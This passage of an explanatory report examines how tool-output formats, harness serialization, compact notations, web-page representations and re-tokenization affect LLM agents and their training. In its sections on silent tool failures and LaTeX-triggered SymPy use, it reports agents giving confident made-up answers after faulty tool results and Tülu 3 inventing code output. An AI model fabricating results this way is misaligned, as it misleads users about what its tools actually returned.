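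The share of problems solved fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Some agents also took up to 9.9% more steps and had up to 23% higher token costs. The effect also depended on the harness. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the least affected models with one harness on one benchmark, and the most affected with the other harness.

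These changes go well beyond formatting. For example, some of the unused code was a decoy, named after a term in the problem report so that an agent searching for that term would find it. Mahmud and colleagues did not test spacing by itself, so their results are not directly comparable with the 8% flip rate in the older models.

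## Tool outputs read by agents

Coding agents spend much of their time reading what tools return, such as files, search results and test logs. Other agents book hotels or look up company accounts through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. The data usually arrives as JSON, and several programs can change it before the model reads it.

### From the API to the model

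Suppose a user asks where flight 1406 lands. The API returns a journey from Munich to Stockholm with a change of planes in Helsinki. In simplified form, with an invented number for the second flight, the response looks like this:

```
{"from": "MUC", "to": "ARN",
 "legs": [
   {"flight": 1406, "from": "MUC", "to": "HEL"},
   {"flight": 1722, "from": "HEL", "to": "ARN"}]}
```

The right answer is HEL, for Helsinki. But ARN, for Stockholm, is also a destination in this response, and it comes first. On the way to the model, the response can change at six points:

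1. The API decides what to send. Many APIs return long lists one page at a time, so the first response may contain 20 journeys out of 300.
2. A wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent, selects and renames fields. If it flattens the journey into one origin and one destination, Helsinki disappears.
3. The harness makes the result fit. It may cut off the end, move the most relevant entries to the top, or save everything in a file for the model to search.
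4. The harness writes the result as text, sometimes in a more compact notation. If it puts the JSON inside a text field of another JSON object, every quotation mark gets a backslash, which changes the tokens.
5. The chat template adds its markup.
6. When the conversation gets long, the harness replaces older material with a shorter version. This is called compaction.

According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), common harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex share the same basic loop, adding tool results to the context and then compacting it before the next round. The details differ, even between model providers. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) ran 24 agents through one harness but needed four adapters to serialize tool calls.

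Some tool outputs have to be shortened to fit in a model's context window. About 20% of the API responses that Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) collected for *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* would not fit in a window of 65,000 tokens, and one response about company filings had nearly five million characters. The paper describes an earlier system that used a language model to prune long responses, then truncated them at 1,024 tokens.

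Saving the result in a file avoids truncation, but the model then reads only the parts it looks for. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared three ways of giving agents the same report from a chemistry simulator: the full text, an index of sections with line numbers, and a text search.

Compaction can also lose information that the agent still needs. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), compaction halved the number of tokens in runs with more than 60,000 tokens per prompt, but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. One group of agents then repeated earlier steps, mostly to fetch data that compaction had dropped.

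### Answering directly or writing code

Kate and colleagues tested how well models use a tool result once they have it in full. They wrote 1,298 questions about real JSON responses from six travel, shopping and company-filing services. Lookup questions asked for one value, such as the number of free rooms of a given type. Filtering questions asked for every entry that met a condition, such as hotels with free parking. Aggregation questions required combining several entries, for example by counting them.

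The 15 models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 open models. Each model either answered directly or wrote a Python function, which software then ran on the response. These are the scores for four of them, with direct answers first and code second:

| Model | Lookup | Filtering | Aggregation | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% / 73% | 44% / 64% | 46% / 74% | 66% / 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% / 65% | 42% / 50% | 60% / 72% | 70% / 62% |
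| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% / 85% | 42% / 61% | 53% / 79% | 65% / 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31% / 78% | 0% / 60% | 58% / 89% | 28% / 75% |

Direct answers were better on lookups for 10 of the 15 models. Code was better on filtering for 14 models and on aggregation for 13. This makes sense because a program can reliably compare every room price with a limit of $112.89, while a model reading the list may miss one.

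Over all questions, the gap between the two methods ranged from 2 to 47 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gap was for gpt-oss-120b, and much of it probably comes from scoring, because the main measure required the reply to match the correct answer almost exactly, with no extra text. gpt-oss-120b got 58% of the aggregation questions right but none of the 394 filtering questions, and it is unlikely to have misread the data in all of them. In one example from another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave the correct number of rooms, 20, but strict scoring counts the reply as wrong because the model kept reasoning for several paragraphs.

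The advantage of code also shrank when models could reason before answering, and direct answers then beat code on aggregation for 10 of the 15 models. Kate and colleagues scored those tests mainly by whether the reply contained the right answer.

Code can also go wrong when the data is unfamiliar. One API stored prices as text starting with "USD", and another had three fields for a room's name, each with a different value. Adding a schema, a description of the fields and their data types, raised Claude Sonnet 4's score with code from 62% to 74%. The schema helped 14 of the 15 models when they wrote code, but only about half when they answered directly.

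### Long responses and wrong entries

The flight question is based on an error that Kate and colleagues found, in which a model answered ARN, the journey's final destination, instead of HEL, the flight's destination. In another case, a model gave the floor area of the wrong type of room. These errors resemble the wrong-cell errors in tables, where models often found the right column but the wrong row.

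As the JSON responses grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large. When Kate and colleagues removed everything the answer did not depend on, the responses became 12 times shorter and accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points. They used the correct solution to decide what to remove, so these gains are the most that shortening could achieve.

In the 80,000-token responses, models also did better when the answer was closer to the end. When the researchers moved the entry with the answer between the first and eighth positions, accuracy varied by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large. However, the prompt template puts the question after the data, so the last entry was also the closest to the question. In an agent's context, the user's question usually comes before the tool result, so the best position may be different.

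Newer models are much better at reading JSON directly. In *HYVE*, Tan, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 a set of 154 questions about JSON data, most of which required counting, averaging or other calculations. GPT-4.1 answered 47% correctly and GPT-5 96%. However, the prompts averaged 26,000 characters, less than half the length of most responses in the earlier test.

### Two compact notations

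TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation) saves tokens by writing JSON's repeated labels only once, above rows of values. The stock list from the first section would look like this:

```
parts[3]{part,code,stock}:
  bolt,"0071",12
  hinge,"0460",3
  bracket,"0318",40
```

TRON (Token Reduced Object Notation) gives the set of labels a name, here A, and uses that name for each record:

```
class A: part,code,stock
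{"parts":[A("bolt","0071",12),A("hinge","0460",3),A("bracket","0318",40)]}
```

Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, compared both with JSON on four agent benchmarks, two with a single round of tool calls and two with many. They tested four open models, one of them with and without thinking. In the first condition, the models read tool descriptions and tool results in the compact notation but still wrote their tool calls in JSON. The changes from JSON, averaged over the four benchmarks, were:

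| Model | TOON: tokens | TOON: accuracy | TRON: tokens | TRON: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | −6% | −7 points | −9% | +3 points |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | −2% | −1 | 0% | −7 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | −18% | −9 | −27% | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | −7% | −8 | −7% | −10 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −10% | −3 | −6% | −4 |

The largest savings are misleading. TRON's 27% saving comes from Qwen3-32B without thinking, and mostly from one benchmark, BFCL, where the model used 60% fewer tokens but its accuracy fell from 93% to 50%. Every other model used more tokens on BFCL with TRON than with JSON. The notation therefore probably did not save those tokens, and the model may have written shorter or incomplete replies.

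The averages also combine effects in opposite directions. With TOON, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell from 89% to 53% on BFCL but rose from 8% to about 21% on another benchmark, MCPToolBenchPP. The second benchmark may be a poor measure of reading, because Llama-4-Scout scored 0% on it with all three notations after failing to follow the required reply format.

In the second condition, the models also wrote their tool calls in the compact notation, and most did worse. Qwen3-32B with thinking lost 16 points with TOON and 14 with TRON compared with JSON, and it used 8% and 11% more tokens. When the harness could not parse a call, the model had to try again, and each extra round used more tokens than the notation saved. Mistral-Small-24B lost 9 points with TOON but less than one with TRON. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B instead averaged 3 points higher with TOON than in the first condition, and Kutschka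 and Geiger have no explanation for this.

They recommend TRON for agents that have many similar tools, and advise against TOON as a default for tasks with many steps. But they did not test tool results separately from tool descriptions, so the effect of compact results alone is unknown. They also did not test any leading closed models, which may cope better with unfamiliar notations.

Tan and colleagues tested TOON with a stronger model, GPT-4.1. TOON used up to 31% fewer tokens than indented JSON, though some of that saving may come from removing the indentation. They warn that TOON can make structured output worse and suggest that models have seen much more JSON in training. The drops they measured were small. Scores fell from 0.99 to 0.97 out of 1 for bar charts and from 4.95 to 4.85 out of 5 for filling in fields from network data. The largest drop, from 4.89 to 4.67, was for written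 summaries, which are not structured output.

### Showing a sample and storing the rest

HYVE, the system that Tan and colleagues built at Cisco, saves far more tokens by withholding most of the data. It finds repeated entries in the input, stores all of them in a temporary database, and shows the model a selection. A note gives the number of omitted rows, which the model can request with a database query.

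On the 154 JSON questions, HYVE raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 47% to 93% and cut token use by 88%. When Tan and colleagues switched off the database queries but still withheld most of the data, accuracy fell to 38%, below the 47% without HYVE. Truncation is therefore risky unless the model can retrieve the missing data.

Models can also drop data when they copy it into their output. GPT-4.1 had to turn 778 exchange rates into a line chart, but wrote only 40 to 120 points. The chart was still valid, but straight lines replaced the missing movements. In HYVE, the model writes only the chart's structure, and software fills in the numbers from the database.

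GPT-5 gained less on the JSON questions, from 96% to 98%, because it had little room to improve. But its score on line charts rose from 0.68 to 0.97, so careful handling of tool data can still help a model that reads JSON well.

### Web pages as HTML or accessibility trees

Agents that use websites often receive each page as text instead of a screenshot. The text can be the page's HTML or its accessibility tree, an outline that browsers maintain for screen readers. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a field for a package's weight takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree. But the tree can have gaps when developers have not made a site fully accessible.

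Software may flatten the tree further. BrowserGym, a widely used framework for web agents, removes elements that have no properties of their own. *Region4Web* (2026) points out that these elements often group related content. Without them, the names, prices and buttons of several products on a shopping page could end up in one flat list.

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, compared HTML with accessibility trees on 330 workplace tasks, such as filling in forms and sorting lists. The trees averaged about 6,700 tokens per step and the HTML about 57,000. These are some of the success rates:

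| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | +17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | +14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 56.7% | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 45.0% | 39.8% | −5.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% | −7.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% | −18.8 |

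The stronger models did better with HTML, while most of the open models did worse. The HTML also contained more information, including which elements lay on top of others, so the inputs differed in more than format. With HTML, GPT-5.1 and Gemini made fewer clicks that another element blocked, but gpt-oss-20b more often tried to use elements that did not exist, possibly because the input was longer.

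The researchers also wrote both the HTML content and the tree content in two formats, one with XML tags and one with indentation. When both had tags, GPT-5.1 still did 13.3 points better with the HTML content than with the tree content, so the extra information in HTML probably accounts for most of the model's gain.

Format still had a large effect of its own. When indentation replaced the tags in the HTML content, the success rate fell from 38.8% to 26.7% for gpt-oss-120b, from 27.6% to 14.8% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 56.7% to 48.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the two larger drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

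HTML does not always hurt small models. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in the styles of different web eras. They tested small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and each model's scores on HTML and accessibility trees were within about 3 points of each other. This may be because these sites were simpler than the workplace software, whose pages can run to 500,000 tokens of HTML.

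If full HTML is too slow or expensive, software can remove parts of it, but removing a single item can make an agent fail. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026), Enomoto and colleagues removed everything an agent had named as relevant at a given step. When the agent then failed, they looked for the smallest set of items whose removal still caused the failure. In 80% of the 59 cases from the workplace tasks, that set was one item, such as a piece of text or the value of a field.

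The important items also differed between sites. Removing all text would have affected 31% of cases from the workplace tasks and 60% from WebLinx, a benchmark with many different websites. The researchers therefore optimized a pruning program for each benchmark. The one for the workplace tasks cut pages to about a fifth of their length and made each step 2.2 times as fast, while Qwen3.5-122B kept 84% of its original success rate.

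### Wrong values without an error message

When a web agent clicks on an element that does not exist, the browser software raises an error, so the agent has a chance to notice and try again. But if an agent reads ARN instead of HEL, there is no error, because the API call succeeded, the JSON is valid, and ARN is a real airport code that appears in the response. The agent could then book a hotel in Stockholm for a traveller who lands in Helsinki.

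Missing data can be just as hard to notice. An agent that receives only the first 20 of 300 journeys may wrongly report that no direct flight exists. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, calls this pattern "silent amplification". A harmless limit in one tool becomes a serious error when an agent treats a partial result as complete.

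Agents are much better at noticing tool failures that come with an error message than those that don't. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into tools in 1,920 trials with six models. When a tool reported an error, the agents recognized a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that happened to coincide with a real fault. Telling the agents to check the result after each call did not close the gap between reported errors and wrong values.

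Other experiments found the same weakness. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident but made-up answer, usually because the agent accepted the faulty data when it first saw them. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that such answers depend almost entirely on whether the tool's response reports the failure. Adding one sentence that told agents how to report a failure made dishonest answers about a tenth as common.

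Software can catch some wrong values in tool outputs by checking rules that every correct output must follow. For example, a search for flights on 3 May should return only flights on that date. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested such checks after measuring silent failures in 15 real APIs. When the software only attached a warning to a suspicious value, agents still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. This fell to 18.2% when the prompt also allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", and to 1.7% when the software withheld the value.

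However, these experiments mostly concern tools that return bad data. In the flight error, the API's response was correct and the model misread it, so a check on the response would not catch the mistake. A better check would compare the model's answer with the output of a short program that looks up flight 1406's destination. If the wrapper has already removed Helsinki, that program has to run on the original response.

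There appears to be no public report of real-world harm traced to the way software serialized a tool result. This is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because an ordinary log of such a failure would show a successful call followed by a plausible answer. To find the cause, an investigator would need both the original API response and the exact text the model received.

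## Tool-call formats and re-encoded transcripts

Agents write structured text as well as reading it. To edit a file or run a command, the model writes a tool call in markup it learned in training. The harness extracts the call, runs it and keeps it in the transcript, so the model rereads its own call on every later turn. Errors can arise when the model writes the call and when software turns the transcript back into tokens.

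### How a model calls a tool

The harness sends the model's provider the conversation so far and a description of each tool, including a schema that lists the permitted arguments. The provider's server combines these into one prompt, with special tokens as markers. If the model writes the markers that open a tool call, the software treats what follows as the tool's name and arguments. The harness then checks the arguments against the schema and runs the tool if they pass. Otherwise, it returns an error message and the model usually tries again.

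Pi, an open-source harness for coding agents, has an edit tool that can make several replacements in a file at once. A call with one replacement has arguments like these:

```
{"path": "shop.py",
 "edits": [
   {"oldText": "total = price",
    "newText": "total = price * count"}]}
```

Anthropic does not publish the exact markup its Claude models use for such calls. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) pieced together a likely version in *Better Models*, partly from markers that had leaked into public text. In this version, a simple argument such as the path appears directly between two tags, while a list such as `edits` is JSON inside a tag. The model therefore has to write program code inside a JSON string, with `\n` for every line break and a backslash before every quotation mark.

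### Invented fields in an edit tool

In July 2026 Ronacher reported that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added fields that Pi's schema does not contain:

```
{"oldText": "total = price",
 "newText": "total = price * count",
 "requireUnique": true}
```

In other calls the extra field was `matchCase`, `notes`, `cost` or `oldText2`. The old and new text were correct to the last byte in the calls Ronacher inspected, but Pi rejected the calls because of the extra fields. Older Claude models did not have this problem. Neither did OpenAI's Codex models, though he had no access to version 5.6. He left out Anthropic's Fable model because he suspected the service might silently switch him to Opus.

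The failure depended on the conversation history. It never occurred when Ronacher started a new conversation and asked for an edit. He could reproduce it only with another user's transcripts, in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and written an edit of several lines. When he continued that user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the transcript halved the failure rate.

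At a failure rate of 20%, the model would need 1.25 calls per edit on average, even if retries failed as often as first attempts. The extra calls would use a modest amount of tokens and time. However, the 20% figure comes from one user's session, and Ronacher does not say how many runs it is based on.

### Training in a forgiving harness

Ronacher's explanation starts with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Its source code is closed, but he could examine a compressed version in the program users install. Claude Code discards unknown fields, accepts several names for the same argument, repairs broken characters and has the model retry some malformed calls. The edit with `requireUnique`, which failed in Pi, would probably have succeeded there.

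Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its newer models with reinforcement learning in Claude Code or a similar harness, rewarding them for completing tasks. In such a harness, a tool call with an invented field still completes the task, so training does little to discourage invented fields.

Claude Code's edit tool also has a simpler shape than Pi's. It takes an old string, a new string and an optional setting, `replace_all`. Ronacher guesses that the models have learned to add an optional field after the two strings. Pi has no such field, so the model makes up a plausible name each time. The invented fields appear just after the model finishes a string of several hundred tokens, when it must either close the object or add another field.

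Ronacher observed the invented fields and Claude Code's tolerance directly, but he inferred the link between them. Anthropic's training environments are not public, and the company does not appear to have replied to his post. His hypothesis fits the variety of invented names and the failures occurring only in newer models. It does not by itself explain why removing earlier reasoning halved the failure rate. Ronacher does not report testing the hypothesis by giving the same models the same transcripts with a simpler edit tool.

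### Ruling out invalid calls

The failures disappeared in Ronacher's runs when he turned on strict mode in Anthropic's API. He presumes that this mode uses constrained decoding, in which software removes every token that would violate the schema before the model picks one. After the `newText` value, the model couldn't write the comma that would introduce a third field, so it would have to close the object.

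OpenAI designed the format of its open gpt-oss models with this in mind. The model writes a marker to show that the body of a call is JSON, and the software can apply the constraint from there.

Strict mode guarantees only that a call matches the tool's schema, so an edit to the wrong line still passes. Anthropic also limits how complex the schema can be in strict mode, and Ronacher thinks this limit is why Claude Code does not use strict mode.

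Pi has since added a similar safeguard. Version 0.84.2 offers strict sampling as an experimental option for the read, bash, edit and write tools. It also accepts a single edit that the model has not put in a list. The release notes do not connect either change to Ronacher's case. Pi already tolerated another mismatch. Its edit tool once took a single pair of strings, and according to the *Changelog*, Pi silently converts these older calls when a user resumes an old session.

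Harnesses could also adapt their tools to the model. Simon Willison (2026), another programmer, asked whether harnesses like Pi should include several edit tools and use the one that works best with the user's model. Claude Code's edit tool searches for text and replaces it, while Codex uses a patch format that OpenAI has trained its models to write.

### Output formats and the quality of answers

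Ronacher had been sceptical of constrained decoding on the grounds that it can lower output quality. Researchers disagree about whether structured output has this effect. *Navigating the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that Tam and colleagues (2024) found that models reasoned less well when they had to produce structured output, and that Kurt challenged this conclusion with experiments on the same datasets. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed structure made answers to medical questions more factual and more complete.

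Output format can have a large effect in information extraction, where a model lists items from a text, such as the people and companies in a news story. In *Lost in Formatting*, Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro (2026) ran more than 280 experiments with fine-tuned models. Changing only the output format sometimes shifted F1, a score that rises when a model finds more of the right items and falls when it lists wrong ones, by more than 40%. The best format depended on the model family and the dataset.

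*Format Matters* found a similar range in 13 open models that received instructions in a prompt. The gaps between output formats were 2 to 46 F1 points, depending on the model and the dataset. Some of the difference may come from the software that reads the answers, since one missing bracket can make a whole JSON list unreadable.

Fine-tuning seems to even out performance across input formats more reliably than across output formats, which is surprising because one might expect a model to do well with any format it has practised. GRAB, the table system described earlier, did about equally well with each input format once researchers had trained it on that format.

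### Coding agents before post-training

Format can matter even more for base models, which usually have had little training on tool calls. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent solves by editing a project's code.

The prompts used no chat template. Each was a log of an agent at work, beginning with the first three steps of another model's attempt, and the base model continued the log. Whenever it wrote a command, the harness ran the command and added the output to the log. If the model repeated an action or tried to submit before changing any code, it received one short hint.

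The researchers compared four ways of writing the log. In the mixed format, a Markdown heading introduced the model's reasoning, and XML tags enclosed each command and its output. Two base models attempted 100 randomly chosen problems three times in each format. These are the average shares of problems they solved in one attempt:

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33% | 14.67% |
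| Markdown | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 27.00% | 38.00% |
| Markdown and XML | 33.00% | 42.00% |

MiMo-V2.5 solved almost three times as many problems with the mixed format as with JSON. Scores near 40% in this test have a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so chance cannot explain JSON's poor results but might explain the mixed format's lead over XML alone.

Qin and colleagues suggest that the mixed format works well because it resembles the structured text and command logs common in pretraining data. The format applied to the whole log, so the test does not show whether JSON caused more trouble when the models read the log or when they wrote the next command.

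A model can also write valid tool calls and still fail to solve most problems. The researchers tracked their own 30-billion-parameter model through pretraining, using the mixed format throughout. Between the first and second stages, the share of valid tool calls rose from 80% to 97%, but the model still solved only 10% of the problems. After a third stage, which added agent logs and longer texts, it solved 27%.

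### What post-training changes

Formats may rank differently in post-trained models than in base models. A base model tends to do best with text that resembles its pretraining data, while post-training gives a model practice with particular tool-call formats. If those formats use JSON, the post-trained model may handle JSON as well as any alternative.

The finished version of MiMo-V2.5 solved 74% of all 500 problems with the ordinary SWE-agent harness, compared with 38% for the base model with the mixed format. It left the code unchanged in 2% of attempts, compared with 35% for the base model. The two runs differed in both training and harness, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Qin and colleagues tested the four formats only on base models.

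A model trained on one format may still do poorly with others. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models that were trained on agent logs in their own chat template before post-training. The largest model then went through reinforcement learning in five areas, including search and tool use. Unfamiliar harness formats were still among its weaknesses in testing, so the developers added a final round of training on demonstrations to address such gaps. This fits Ronacher's idea that a model can adapt to one harness and do worse in another, but it is not evidence of how Anthropic trained Claude.

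### The same text as different tokens

Once a tool call is in the transcript, the harness sends it back to the model as text, and the tokenizer encodes that text again. This produces the canonical tokenization, which can differ from the tokens the model wrote. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes "having" as "h" and "aving", and the tokenizer later encodes it as "hav" and "ing".

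He et al. describe two other ways a transcript can change between turns. A chat template may format a message differently once other messages follow it. Qwen's template, for instance, can remove a marker that opened the model's reasoning in an earlier turn. Software that handles tool calls may also repair a call or change its spacing before returning it, so the model later reads text it did not write.

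A few re-encoded tokens probably do little harm in ordinary use, since instruction-tuned models keep most of their performance even with randomly chosen tokenizations. Re-encoded tokens are a bigger concern in training.

### Credit for tokens the model did not write

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the tokens of good attempts more likely and those of bad attempts less likely. In its simplest form, the update to the model's weights is proportional to

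A × gradient of [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + …]

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A, the advantage, is the attempt's score minus the average score for the same task.

If the model generated "h" and "aving", the training update should use the probabilities of those two tokens. But a trainer that receives only the text will encode it again, as "hav" and "ing", and use the probabilities of those tokens instead. A good score then raises the probability of two tokens the model never generated.

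Re-encoding can also distort the advantage. To save computation, training software joins consecutive turns into one sample when the later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the earlier turn. If one token has changed, the software has to start a new sample. Suppose a successful attempt, with a score of 1, becomes three samples this way, while a failed attempt, with a score of 0, remains one sample. The result depends on how the software calculates the average:

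| Average taken over | Average score | Advantage of success | Advantage of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1/2 | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| Samples | 3/4 | +1/4 | −3/4 |

He and his colleagues prefer to average over attempts, because an accident of tokenization should not affect how much credit an attempt gets. Existing training frameworks differ on this. In the team's training runs for a coding agent, only 36% of attempts remained a single sample, and the average was 2.4 samples per attempt. Re-encoding was only one possible cause, since harnesses also split attempts when they summarize long histories or start additional agents.

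### How far new tokens move an update

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how re-tokenization changes a single training update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, while it was learning three-digit addition. They computed an update from eight attempts with the original tokens. Then they split one random token in each attempt in two, such as "The" into "T" and "he", and computed the update again from the same starting point. The text and scores stayed the same.

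For comparison, they also computed an update from eight different attempts at other problems of the same kind. Their measure is a ratio:

R = distance between updates after splitting tokens / distance between updates after changing the batch

They divided each distance by the average length of the two updates, so that longer updates would not count as more different. R was 0.556, so splitting about one token in 25 changed the update a little more than half as much as replacing the whole batch did.

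R was higher when Dong and Qin split the earliest suitable token in each attempt (0.715) than when they split the latest (0.433). It rose to 0.945 when they split about a third of the tokens. R also increased with the share of split tokens in the three larger models they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

These results come from training a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory. When Dong and Qin trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B instead, the average R across different shares of split tokens fell from 0.764 to 0.511.

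The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from one batch to the next, so their effects might add up over a training run. But Dong and Qin measured this only from fixed starting points, and the shared direction could change as the model learns.

### Why new weights cannot undo the change

Giving some tokens more weight than others during training cannot, in general, correct for re-encoding. Dong and Qin prove this using a simplified model that stores its probabilities in tables.

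If each text is a single token, one table holds all four probabilities. Making ab more likely also shifts the balance between ba and bb:

change in log(p(ba) / p(bb)) = λ × (p(bb) − p(ba))

Here λ is the step size. If p(ba) is 0.3, p(bb) is 0.1 and λ is 1, ba goes from 3 times as likely as bb to about 2.5 times as likely.

If each letter is a token, the model has separate tables for the first letter, the letter after a, and the letter after b. Producing ab updates only the first two tables, so ba stays exactly 3 times as likely as bb, whatever weights the trainer uses. The two versions can match only if neither update changes anything.

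The proof does not cover neural networks, whose weights are shared across contexts, so the evidence for them is experimental. Dong and Qin tried five training objectives that weight tokens differently, and all left a large gap between the two updates.

### How often tokens change in practice

Real re-encoding changes far fewer tokens than these experiments did. Dong and Qin collected 2,048 attempts for each of their four models in three settings, one with addition and two with school maths problems. They converted every attempt to text and encoded it again. The highest rates of change were 5.2% of attempts and 0.08% of tokens. Splitting one token in 25 changes 50 times as many tokens.

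The type of change also differed. Re-encoding merged tokens in 201 of the 274 altered passages and split them in only 8. In most of the others, it moved a token boundary, as with "having".

Agents may have more trouble with changes to the text itself. Parsing a tool call and writing it out again changed the text in all nine examples that Dong and Qin constructed, and reapplying a chat template changed it in four of six examples. Their measurements of R do not cover such changes.

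They also tested whether split tokens make the finished model worse by training 18 pairs of models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Both models in a pair learned from the same attempts, but the researchers had split a tenth of the tokens for one of them. The model with the original tokens scored higher in 14 pairs, and the average lead was 1.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 3.8 points, so the true average effect could be zero.

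Even in control pairs that differed only in the order of the training data, the difference in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. The preregistered analysis left out pairs in which the model with the original tokens scored below 10%. This removed two pairs and raised the average lead to 2.9 points (interval 1.0 to 4.6). But Dong and Qin point out that this rule favours the original tokens, and they give more weight to the result for all 18 pairs. Even if the effect is real, a rate of one token in ten is more than 100 times the highest rate they found in practice.

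### Keeping the original tokens

Training software can avoid the problem by storing the token IDs the model generated and passing them to the trainer instead of text. *T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) used this method to train a 122-billion-parameter model on tasks in a computer terminal, some of which took more than 300 turns.

At each turn, their software checks whether the new prompt begins with exactly the tokens from the turn before. If a few tokens at the boundary differ, it looks for the fewest it can drop to make the rest match. If the text is the same but the tokens are not, it keeps the ones the model originally wrote. Tool outputs stay in the sample as context, but the trainer does not reward or penalize their tokens. In a check of 1,402 samples, the software found no drift in any token that counted toward an update.

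Yang and colleagues also measured how far the trainer's probabilities differed from those computed when the model generated the tokens. The average gap in log probability was 0.021 without their fixes and 0.013 with them. The drop can't be attributed to the token-ID fix alone, because a second fix made the trainer use the same parts of the network that had produced each token.

Restoring the original tokens can create a new mismatch, as He and colleagues warn. Suppose the model wrote "h" and "aving" in one turn, but its next prompt contained "hav" and "ing". If the trainer restores the original tokens, it evaluates the next turn with a prompt the model never received. The repair in T1 appears to have this problem when only the tokens differ.

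Agent Lightning joins two turns only if their tokens match exactly and otherwise starts a new sample. This preserves the prompts the model received, but the trainer has to process some text more than once. A harness that sends the stored token IDs back to the model would avoid both the mismatch and the repeated processing, as long as it does not edit the earlier messages.

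## Formatting that triggers behavior learned in training

Ronacher had no access to Claude's training data, so he could only guess why the models invent fields when a tool's schema is unfamiliar. Researchers have traced some other behaviors to training, because the training data were public or because they had fine-tuned the models themselves. In several of these cases, a change in the prompt's format triggered the behavior.

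### How a format becomes a cue

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains causally how a model picks up accidental links from a batch of training data. The intention of whoever assembles the batch determines both the task it teaches and the persona behind the answers. Because the two occur together in every example, the model can't learn one from fine-tuning without the other. A model can pick up accidental links to formatting in the same way.

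Tülu 3 shows how strong such a link can be. The research institute Ai2 made it by post-training Llama 3.1, and published all the training data. Murray and colleagues examined one of its maths collections, NuminaMath, which makes up 6.8% of the examples in the first stage of post-training. LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, appears in 23% of NuminaMath's prompts, compared with 0.07% of prompts in the other maths collections. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, is used in 65% of NuminaMath's answers.

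These figures make LaTeX a good predictor of SymPy. Even if the other maths collections were ten times as large as NuminaMath, about 97% of the maths prompts with LaTeX would come from NuminaMath. If SymPy is as common in NuminaMath's answers to prompts with LaTeX as in its other answers, at least 63% of all the maths prompts with LaTeX have a SymPy answer. A model that learns this link will predict its training data better, even though LaTeX does not make Python any more useful for solving a problem.

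### Maths problems with LaTeX added

The link is harmful because Tülu 3 cannot run Python. When it writes SymPy code, it may go on to make up the output.

To test the effect, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX markup to problems from another collection, MetaMathQA, without changing the maths. For example, 1,000,000 became $1,000,000$. With the markup, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because the made-up results were often wrong.

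The habit also persisted through the later stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers, even though made-up calculations often lead to wrong answers.

The rise in SymPy use closely matches the pattern in the training data. The cause of the lower accuracy is less certain, because the comparison covers only versions of Tülu 3. The example Murray and colleagues print also begins with `\begin{text}`, which is not a standard LaTeX environment, so some of the drop could come from odd markup that would lower other models' accuracy too.

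### Reasoning questions that look like data extraction

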